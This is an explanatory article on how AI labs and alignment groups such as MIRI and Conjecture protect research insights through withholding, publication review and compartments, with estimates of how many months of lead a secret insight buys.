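# How AI Labs Protect Research Insights by Withholding and Hinting Instead of Classification

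## What an AI lab protects when its main asset is an idea

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies and research groups that build large AI models. They train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it, over weeks or months, until it does what its designers want. Training requires computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Compute and data are bulky and expensive, but an algorithm may fit in a paragraph that a competent rival can read and use.

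Governments protect their own sensitive research by classifying it, a form of secrecy backed by criminal law. A private lab can't classify its research, so it protects its ideas mainly by choosing what to publish, limiting which employees know about them, watching what its public statements imply, and binding collaborators and departing staff by contract.

### Insights and weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some insights concern the main training run, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data at scale. Others concern post-training, when a lab refines a raw model into a usable one, or inference, when the finished model answers its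 users. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes compute, raw datasets, finished models and general knowledge already shared across the field.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A lab stores them as large files, so it can keep them on a few guarded servers and off every laptop. RAND's earlier framework for weights includes this rule at its second security level. The rule removes a class of attacks on employees' own machines.

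No comparable rule works for an insight. Researchers write it into code on their own computers, describe it in design documents, argue about it in chat channels and show it on slides to executives. Part of it is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have not written down. Experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party.

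Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published would have had an advantage that grew with each generation of models, if they had the compute, data and engineers to use it. Someone without those resources could still sell the idea to a better-equipped buyer. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a lab that guards its insights has to guard its weights too.

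### What makes an insight hard to keep

RAND lists four properties that affect how well a lab can secure an insight (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its value to others (transferability and shelf life). Two cases from the report fall near opposite ends of the range.

The first case is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies most current language models. For each word in a text, attention computes how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from each in proportion. The whole operation fits on one line, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the words and d is the length of a row in Q and K. The second case is a custom training pipeline, the tens of thousands of lines of code that a lab uses to turn raw text into a finished model.

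The attention mechanism and the pipeline differ most in size. An engineer can memorise the mechanism in a minute and take it without leaving a trace. The pipeline is too large to memorise, so a thief has to copy files, and a lab can watch for copying.

*Access* is the number of people who must know the insight to do their jobs. If Google had kept attention secret, everyone who wrote model code or tuned it to run faster would still have needed to know all of it. The pipeline probably involves more people, but most of them work on only one part, so the lab can divide knowledge of it the same way.

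An insight's *medium* is where it is held, which determines what kinds of theft can succeed. Attention would be in people's heads and on whiteboards as well as in code, and anyone who obtained a model's code and weights could work it out from them. The pipeline is mostly a code repository, plus its developers' tacit knowledge of why they chose each setting. Most insights exist in several media at once. A training recipe kept in code, documents and developers' memories is vulnerable to hacking, document theft and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone through ordinary conversation without revealing the purpose. RAND therefore declines to assign particular safeguards to particular types of insight.

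*Observability* is how easily outsiders can detect the insight from the product. The report notes that published benchmark scores, a model's outputs and its response times can reveal part of its architecture. Response times would have exposed a secret form of attention, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, and a customer could have noticed that pattern by timing the model's responses. A finished model reveals far less about the software used to train it.

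The attention mechanism is valuable because it is transferable. It works across languages, images, audio and protein structures, on almost any hardware. A company's pipeline is built for its own chips, data formats and model family, so a rival might spend as long adapting it as writing a new one.

An insight's *shelf life* depends on how long it stays useful and how long it takes somebody else to find it independently. Attention is still in use nine years after publication. Because Google published it, we can't know how long the company could have kept it to itself. The pipeline becomes less useful with each generation of hardware, while competitors write their own equivalents.

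Compared with the pipeline, attention therefore has less of nearly every property that helps a defender and more of both properties that attract a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot assume that its most valuable ideas are also its largest and most cumbersome.

### Classified information and trade secrets

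Classified information is information that a government has made legally secret. Officials mark the documents, vet the people who may read them and prosecute those who disclose them. The handling rules also cover buildings and daily routines. RAND grades protection for insights in five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. The highest level borrows from government practice and includes shielded rooms built to the intelligence community's standard, staff with security clearances, no remote work, and two people present whenever data moves between isolated areas.

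A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The government doesn't mark the information or vet the people who learn it. The owner decides who may know it, mostly by contract, and can sue anyone who breaks the contract or steals the information. Protection ends once the secret is public, and the law doesn't protect against a competitor who reaches the same idea independently or works it out from a product bought on the open market. Baake (2026) writes in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* that courts increasingly have to decide whether AI models and algorithms qualify as trade secrets.

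Most lab research falls under trade-secret law because private companies produce it. In the United States, ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. That excludes a method that a company's employees devise with the company's money, unless the company does the work for the government or a special statute on nuclear research or patents applies. Trade-secret law requires a company to take reasonable steps to keep its information secret, so a lab that lets an idea circulate freely may lose both the secret and its legal claim to it.

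The vocabulary comes partly from government and partly from cryptography. Under *need-to-know*, people receive only the information their task requires. A *compartment* is a defined body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. Results that are *nondisclosed by default* stay inside the lab unless someone decides to release them. In *prepublication review*, reviewers examine a paper or talk before release to decide what the authors must remove or delay.

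Even a careful lab reveals information by *allusion*, meaning any public sign of a withheld insight short of stating it, such as a hint, a refusal to answer, a silence or a released product. Sometimes a lab wants credit for an insight without disclosing it. It can then publish a *commitment*, a code that fixes a hidden text so that the lab can later prove what the text said and that it existed when the code was published. A *zero-knowledge proof* goes further and lets the lab convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

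### Three reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason to protect an insight is commercial. With an insight that halves the compute needed for a given result, a lab can spend half as much on computing or train a better model for the same cost. RAND researchers warn that a leak could erase a lead that took years and billions of dollars to establish.

Some researchers also fear speeding up dangerous AI. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, and in AI it is usually an idea that would hasten dangerous capabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think post-training and inference methods deserve particular attention because they are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a model that anyone may download. Anson Ho's February 2026 survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes a slower route to the same danger.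 Once the leading models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices will soon be able to afford to train such models themselves, if better algorithms spread easily and keep cutting the cost of training. But most insights improve AI in general, including for medical uses. RAND's report calls the net effect of spreading them highly contested and takes no side.

The third reason is national security. A country short of advanced chips can make up part of the shortage with better algorithms. The report's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while reportedly using about a tenth of the compute and budget. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its published figure of 5.6 million dollars covers only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total hardware spending well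 above 500 million. The example doesn't involve theft, but it supports the claim that algorithms can substitute for hardware, which would make them worth stealing.

These reasons call for keeping an idea from different people and for different lengths of time. A lab with purely commercial motives has no reason to keep an idea from an academic who will never compete with it, or to keep it secret once competitors have caught up. A lab worried about an infohazard would want to keep the idea from friendly labs too, possibly permanently. A government worried about foreign rivals might not mind if two domestic companies shared the idea.

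### What an insight is worth in time

The commercial value of an insight can be expressed as a lead in months. Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Suppose two labs have the same chips and equally good methods, until one of them finds an insight that multiplies its effective compute by m and keeps it secret. The other lab never learns the insight, but its methods improve in other ways by a factor g each year. After t years its efficiency has grown by gᵗ, and it reaches the level that the insight gave the first lab when gᵗ = m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

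t = ln(m) / ln(g)

An insight that doubles effective compute (m = 2) gives a lab a lead of t = 0.693/1.099 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, if algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, the lead is 0.693/1.792 = 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. The first lab keeps improving too, so t measures how far behind the second lab is, not how long it will take to catch up.

The calculation also holds the number of chips constant. RAND estimates that training compute for leading models grows roughly fivefold a year. If a lab's compute grows at that rate while its algorithms improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it passes the same mark in about 3.1 months.

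In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured m for individual innovations by training small language models with single components swapped for older ones and finding how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations gained less than 1.5 times, and only a handful approached or exceeded 2. An insight with m = 2 is therefore large, and one with m = 1.5 is worth 4.4 months at g = 3. The gains also overlap, so a lab that already has many good methods gets less from one more. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times over an older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

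The transformer is the main exception, and its m depends on how much compute its holder has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the step from the older LSTM architecture, which reads text one word at a time, to the transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. At g = 3, the formula gives leads of 4.0 and 5.3 years. A thief with few chips would have gained much less than a large competitor. Both leads are probably underestimates for a rival lab that never found the transformer. Such a lab would have advanced more slowly than g, because the transformer accounts for most of the progress that g measures over those years.

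When outsiders can see an insight, this estimate overstates how long the lead lasts. Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10 times on some benchmarks from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At g = 3, that gain implies a lead of 25 months, but DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months.

### How fast algorithms improve

Everything in the formula now hangs on g, and nobody knows g well. The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and which RAND adopts. The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C and fitted it to training compute F:

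C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6. The weak point is k, which the team could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied fourfold progress a year and another twentyfold, and the full range was 1 to 50.

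Several other estimates use different evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a rate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has the advantage of including post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on the open recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Their figure is low partly because some methods help only at larger scale and because they left out post-training and synthetic data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, isolates the effect of algorithms by holding data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a high estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability.

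| Source | What it covers | g per year | Lead from m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 18.4 months |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 17.7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 11.2 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Task length, post-training included | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
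| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training, post-training included | 10 | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capability | 60 | 2.0 months |

Several estimates are around 3 or 4, including a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such estimates measure different things, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For example, the threefold rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025) concerns the cost of running models and doesn't directly measure the cost of training them.

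The statistics are fragile too, because labs rarely disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid this assumption, but they extrapolate from very small models across several orders of magnitude of compute.

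Estimates of g in Ho's survey range from about 1.1 to 300 a year. His own best guess has an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Over that interval, a doubling of effective compute is worth between two months and a year. The right value also depends on the rival. A lab well behind the leaders can learn from models already on the market, so a catch-up rate like MIRI's describes it better than a frontier rate. A competitor at the frontier has only its own research and whatever others publish. If all the leading labs withhold more, its g falls and each secret is worth more months.

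## Deciding which results to withhold

Most research groups publish their results unless someone objects. But in 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, began withholding most of its work by default. Staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its staff fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could wipe out humanity if someone builds it before solving alignment. They call their research "deconfusion", the search for concepts clear enough that people can think about alignment without talking nonsense. MIRI sells nothing, so its reasons for secrecy were not commercial, and it explained them at length.

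### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI's staff believed that they had little time and that explaining their work to outsiders used up too much of it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes how someone who expects AGI within two years might see writing as standing around. But posting rough notes instead of polished papers saves most of the writing time, so a shortage of time isn't a reason to keep the ideas secret. In the discussion below Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Donald Hobson suggested posting rough notes on ideas that staff were confident were safe.

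MIRI also thought its unfinished ideas would be of little use to anyone else. Nate Soares, its executive director, compared them with the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But Maxwell reached his equations by reading Faraday, so an idea that is useless to nearly every reader can still matter greatly to one. Hobson added that future MIRI researchers would have to learn the field from its published work. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, feared duplicating what MIRI already knew.

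MIRI described focus as a smaller reason for withholding results. Soares observed that people working alone or far from their colleagues have often done the early work in a science, and that start-up founders report concentrating better when nobody is watching. Ben Pace, another commenter, found this convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on what he had gained from working in isolation for three years. These examples can't show how often isolation helps, because they are all of people who succeeded, and isolated researchers who spent years on a mistake rarely become famous.

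The most serious reason was that insights about alignment might also make AI more capable. MIRI used two analogies to show why this is hard to predict. The first is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 becomes a number between 2 and 3. Programmers use it to keep rounding errors within known bounds, and it doesn't speed up the calculation. If an alignment insight resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI would want every AI developer to have it.

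Probability theory is a different case, because researchers relied on it to discover machine learning. An engineer can build a program that recognises cats in photographs without thinking much about probability, and the theory alone isn't enough to build one. A similar alignment insight could help people build more powerful AI many years later, in a way nobody foresaw. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which analogy would fit, so it favoured long delays.

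This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that unfinished ideas are useless to outsiders. Both can be true only if outsiders could eventually develop the ideas into something powerful, in which case they might also develop them into something useful for alignment. The argument also depends on how far away AGI is. MIRI conceded that its work could hardly affect capabilities if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and they thought it more plausible that someone could build a dangerous AGI with few further advances in algorithms. By MIRI's own reasoning, that weakens the case for secrecy.

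Finally, MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in private. They reported that they avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered when working in public, and that their brainstorming went further at retreats and in rooms where everybody had agreed to keep the discussion confidential. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety only before releasing it more widely. David Manheim, commenting on the announcement, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing defences in public in case they give attackers ideas.

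The evidence for this effect comes from the researchers' own reports, and they knew whether they were in a closed room and had reason to expect a benefit. Nobody counted the results from open and closed sessions. The reports are also about temporary retreats and particular rooms, so they support holding private sessions and deciding afterwards what to publish, but they are much weaker evidence for keeping most of an organisation's output private for years.

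MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, visitors and scholars elsewhere would give less feedback, and MIRI would have less to show donors. It would also have to spend effort on keeping the secrets. Soares acknowledged real damage to collaboration with outsiders working on the same problems, and could offer them little beyond an invitation to get in touch or join the staff. He still expected the policy to speed up research on balance.

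MIRI's funding held up, at least at first. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about 6.4 million dollars in donations that year and slightly more than 7.4 million in spending, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its formal winter fundraiser. But one foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave about two thirds of the donations, so the total doesn't show that donors in general will pay for research they can't read.

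### A written procedure for sorting results

MIRI's announcement doesn't specify who decides on a release or by what steps. Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, published rules on both in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The rules cover only information that could advance AGI capabilities and explicitly exclude anything that would merely embarrass the company.

Conjecture's examples include code, techniques and theories that let people train neural networks faster. They also include the mere fact that the company uses, or is interested in, a technique somebody else has already published. Conjecture reasons that revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

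Staff give each project one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | How staff can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Specified groups, such as the company or part of the alignment community | All members agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
| Public | Everyone | Not applicable |

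Conjecture prefers to label whole projects or code repositories because individual ideas are very hard to track. It also discourages the private label because group boundaries are vague and staff can't be sure who belongs to a group.

When a project starts, its leader meets the infohazard coordinator, who at Conjecture is the chief executive. They work out what information the project covers, where it already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should. If they choose the secret or private label, they create an *access document*, which names the people or groups who may know and lists any details that members may mention more widely. They then move all existing files to a folder that only those people can open. The access document is a minor security risk, but Conjecture accepts it because members need to know whom they can talk to.

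A member who wants to bring a new person into a secret project first asks the project leader, then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto a newcomer even when the whole team approves. People on secret projects may tell colleagues at the company that they work on one, but nothing more. They share details by word of mouth where possible, which leaves fewer documents to steal but also fewer records of who told whom.

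The coordinator sees every secret and private project, so staff have someone to consult and whoever runs the company has a full picture of what it is working on and what it is deliberately leaving alone. This also concentrates risk, because one careless or disloyal coordinator could expose everything. Early readers of the policy also noticed that a busy coordinator who answers slowly will hold up every team that needs permission to talk to someone.

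The rules favour secrecy in doubtful cases. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator must accept unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to decide at once. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should begin as secret. If researchers on a public project become unsure about a new line of work, they can split it off as a secret project, investigate it there, and return it to the public project if it proves harmless.

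One person can therefore start a secret project, but everyone involved must agree to open it up. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of favouring release, a team of ten has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of agreeing unanimously to release, and a team of twenty has a 12 percent chance. Colleagues persuade one another, so their votes aren't independent, but a larger team is still more likely to include someone who refuses. Some bias towards secrecy makes sense because nobody can take back a published idea, but the size of the team has no obvious connection with how dangerous the idea is.

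Conjecture asks staff and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements and dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate, and a deputy takes over if the coordinator is the suspect. Conjecture treats honest mistakes more leniently so that people will report them quickly.

### Not publishing and not being robbed

All of these rules govern what staff choose to reveal. They don't protect against a hacker who breaks into the folder, a risk Conjecture handles with separate security measures that it keeps private. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this distinction in November 2017 in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He graded projects separately on *closure*, their ability to keep ideas within a trusted group, and *operational security*, their ability to prevent theft.

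| Level | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff may decline to publish, at some cost to their standing | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Improving | An approved group within the project keeps its work to itself | Encryption and nondisclosure agreements stop amateur thieves |
| Adequate | Everyone accepts closure, and information goes only to those who need it | A major government couldn't steal the work unnoticed without unusual effort |
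| Excellent | None given | Military-grade protection |

A lab with good closure and poor operational security keeps its ideas from academics and law-abiding competitors but loses them to spies. A lab with the opposite combination guards its servers, but its researchers explain the same methods at conferences. Yudkowsky argued that when two projects merge, each of these protections falls to the level of the weaker partner.

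His description of token closure explains well how social pressure can defeat secrecy without anyone ordering the researcher to publish. A colleague always remarks that somebody else will publish the idea within six months anyway, and implies that it is arrogant to think otherwise. Conjecture's rule that the coordinator should normally accept a request for secrecy addresses this problem, because the researcher no longer has to win an argument.

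Yudkowsky wanted closure so that a careful project could stay at least a year ahead of less careful ones and use that time to make its AI safe. By the formula in the previous section, if algorithms improve threefold a year (g = 3), a one-year lead requires withholding methods that multiply effective compute by 3, and the two-year lead he considered adequate requires a factor of 9. Most individual innovations multiply effective compute by less than 1.5. Even if their gains multiplied in full, a lab would need at least three innovations of that size for a one-year lead and six for a two-year lead, so withholding one or two outstanding results would rarely be enough.

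### Publication review at the large labs

Large commercial labs have revealed less about their rules than Conjecture has. Anthropic has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs each release's expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. In that statement, Anthropic doesn't identify the reviewers or say how often they block a paper.

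Most of what is publicly known about Google DeepMind's rules comes from the press. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab, that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The Next Web covered the report in *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper deserved publication.

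A current researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. The arithmetic in the previous section helps explain why. At 2017 levels of compute, a rival without the transformer would have been about four years behind a lab that had it. A six-month embargo would have preserved that lead for six months, plus however long rivals took to adopt the method. A lab that publishes after a fixed embargo gives up little when the insight is small, but most of the insight's value when it is large.

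Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former DeepMind researcher who thought the company now cared more about products than about publishing for the public good. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the review covers more than algorithmic insights. A paper about a model's poor performance gives competitors no new method. Withholding it protects the company's reputation, which Conjecture's policy rules out as a reason for secrecy. These articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another.

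It is also hard to judge whether the stricter review helped DeepMind commercially. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (August 2026) reported that the lab had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize AI coding. Publishing more might have put the lab further behind, or it might have helped its researchers through a freer exchange of ideas.

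### The case against withholding

Secrecy can slow everyone else down. The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation. A start-up has an interest in reading a rich competitor's research for free, but Google's publication of the transformer shows that the concern is reasonable. People who fear rapid progress in AI see the same slowdown as a benefit. The disagreement is partly about whether faster progress is desirable, which evidence about publication can't settle.

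Another objection to withholding, independent of speed, is that outsiders can't correct mistakes in work they never see. In the discussion of MIRI's policy, John Maxwell described NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software independently, on the assumption that they won't all make the same error. He thought AI safety needed independent teams for the same reason. He also argued that MIRI's announcement used "optimization" for two things with little in common: finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, and an agent's efforts to change its surroundings. He could raise this point only because MIRI had published the announcement.

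MIRI's technical results from that period were harder to examine. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI system could justify trusting the successors it builds. He promised a paper "soon", then changed this to "eventually". Until it appears, readers can't check the result. MIRI did publish logical induction, a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy, which had thought poorly of MIRI's earlier technical work, became more favourable after that paper.

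MIRI's defenders replied that openness had brought MIRI little scrutiny. Most academics and companies ignored its papers, and the few outsiders who engaged with them mainly said they didn't see how the approach would succeed. This is a fair point about MIRI, but it doesn't apply to a large lab, whose papers attract thousands of expert readers with an incentive to test the results.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and her colleagues were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor also met resistance when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. The objection was that discussing the subject openly would bring AGI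 closer. She found that such rules made it hard to discuss the secrecy itself.

Some readers defended these rules, arguing that if a project must stay secret, it is reasonable to hide its existence too, and that some researchers find it simpler to say nothing than to work out what they may say in each conversation. Others answered that knowing who works on a secret project reveals almost nothing about the ideas in it, and that MIRI's own staff were the people most likely to handle those ideas with care. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor responded to critics who said she had left out the real cause of her mental health problems, but that dispute mostly concerns other parts of her account.

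Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, so her experience doesn't show how it worked afterwards. But it bears on the claim that researchers think more freely when their work is private. Soares expected privacy to help because researchers could share ideas with colleagues before worrying about publication. They lose much of that benefit if they can't ask about each other's work.

Even a well-run policy may fail if other labs follow different rules. Vanessa Kosoy, who has done theoretical research with MIRI, complained that organisations made their rules privately and didn't coordinate them. She asked alignment researchers to agree publicly on which results to publish, whom to consult, and how to handle the rest. Suppose five labs find the same result, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of deciding that it is safe to release. The result stays secret only if all five withhold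 it, so the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If one lab releases it, the other four have accepted the drawbacks of secrecy for no benefit.

One proposed standard compares a result with the average output of all research, including the lab's own. It assumes that alignment research must reach its goal before capabilities research does, so a result is worth publishing if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than the average. Suppose that everyone else produces 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capability each year, while the lab produces 1 unit of alignment and no capability. The lab then finds a result worth 0.15 units of alignment and 1 of capability. This is better than the outside field's ratio of 0.1, but publishing it would bring AGI a tenth of a year closer. In that time the field and the lab would together have produced 0.2 units of alignment, so the lab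 should withhold the result. Nobody can measure these units, so the rule is mainly useful for organising an argument.

Kosoy's proposal also met practical objections. A detailed standard would need a list of what AI still lacks, and publishing that list could help people build AGI. A rule written in advance may also fit a truly new discovery badly. Kosoy wanted to withhold results from the wider AI field and saw no reason to consult it about the standard, but a critic thought it unwise to set rules for a field's research without involving the researchers. Kosoy expected most alignment results to be published as long as no single group could build a safe AGI alone. She thought the case for secrecy would grow stronger as one group came close to doing so.

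### What became of MIRI's research

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the main research it had been keeping private had "largely failed". The project, which began in 2017, sought new foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers during training. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He had expected the policy of keeping research private to speed up the work, but he said progress had been too slow.

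MIRI kept most of its other research private too, but that year it published Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings, and Kosoy's work on how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time. They had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they expected.

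The history doesn't show whether secrecy caused this outcome. MIRI adopted its policy soon after it began an unusually speculative research programme, and no comparable group pursued the same ideas openly. MIRI's leaders also thought that the wider field, which published much more, had made far too little progress. An outside reader might have found the flaw quickly or might have had nothing to add. Because most of the work remains unpublished, other researchers can't find out which, and a team that tries the same approach today could unknowingly repeat the failure.

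## Limiting who knows inside the lab

A lab that decides not to publish an idea still has to decide which of its employees may know it. If all employees can read everything, they can easily answer one another's questions, but an intruder can read everything too. GZERO Media's *Oh btw, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* relays a *New York Times* report that a private individual broke into an OpenAI employee forum in 2023 and accessed internal secrets. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and some employees worried that a foreign government could get in too.

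Need-to-know reduces what such an intruder can find. At its simplest it is a habit that managers encourage, and a compartment makes it formal.

### How a lab builds a compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the central principle for protecting insights. In their framework, a lab starts with a written access record, much like Conjecture's access document, that also covers the code repositories and computers holding the information. Each person listed in the record signs a nondisclosure agreement specific to that compartment. The lab also picks a codeword that doesn't describe the contents, so staff can name the compartment in a support ticket without revealing its subject. Software checks the record whenever somebody tries to open a file, and logs any information that moves between compartments.

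The lab has to choose where to draw the boundaries between compartments. It might separate new architectures from methods of processing training data, research prototypes from systems already in use, or general improvements from methods that apply mainly to a dangerous capability. A narrow compartment exposes less when someone breaks into it, but the people inside need to ask for outside information more often.

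### One request at each security level

RAND illustrates its five insight security levels (ISLs) with a fictional company called FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a combination of techniques and settings, or "recipe", that produces a model of a given ability with much less compute than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on a different team, which chooses training data. To decide what to prioritise next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

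In a lab that doesn't compartmentalize information, Dr. Chen messages a colleague on the training team, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Chen downloads it to her laptop. Nobody has approved this, and nobody can later work out how many copies exist. An intruder who gets into the account of Chen or anyone else in the channel gets the complete recipe, which RAND values at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute.

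**ISL1.** The company encrypts and logs its messages, and staff log in with two-factor authentication. But any logged-in employee can open any team's repository, so Dr. Chen reads the full recipe without asking anyone. Her account is now harder to break into, but an intruder who gets in can read the recipe and every other team's insights.

Under **ISL2**, only the training team and people with a clear need can open the training team's repository. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. An intruder in her account gets that summary and her own team's files. This arrangement depends on managers' judgement, and a helpful team leader could still send her the whole recipe.

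**ISL3.** The training team's compartment now has the codeword ALPINE, and the data team's is SUMMIT. The person responsible for ALPINE approves Dr. Chen's request, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The summary is labeled with its source and reaches her through a logged channel. Since nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, monitoring software alerts the security staff. An intruder who takes over all of SUMMIT's systems gets the summary but not the recipe. If the intruder uses her account to request material from several other compartments, the pattern should set off another alert.

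**ISL4.** Two ALPINE members must approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a mark unique to her, so the company can trace it to her if it turns up at a competitor. If she uses the summary in a document of her own, the operating system labels that document too and limits where she can copy it. Each compartment encrypts its files with its own keys, so an intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files.

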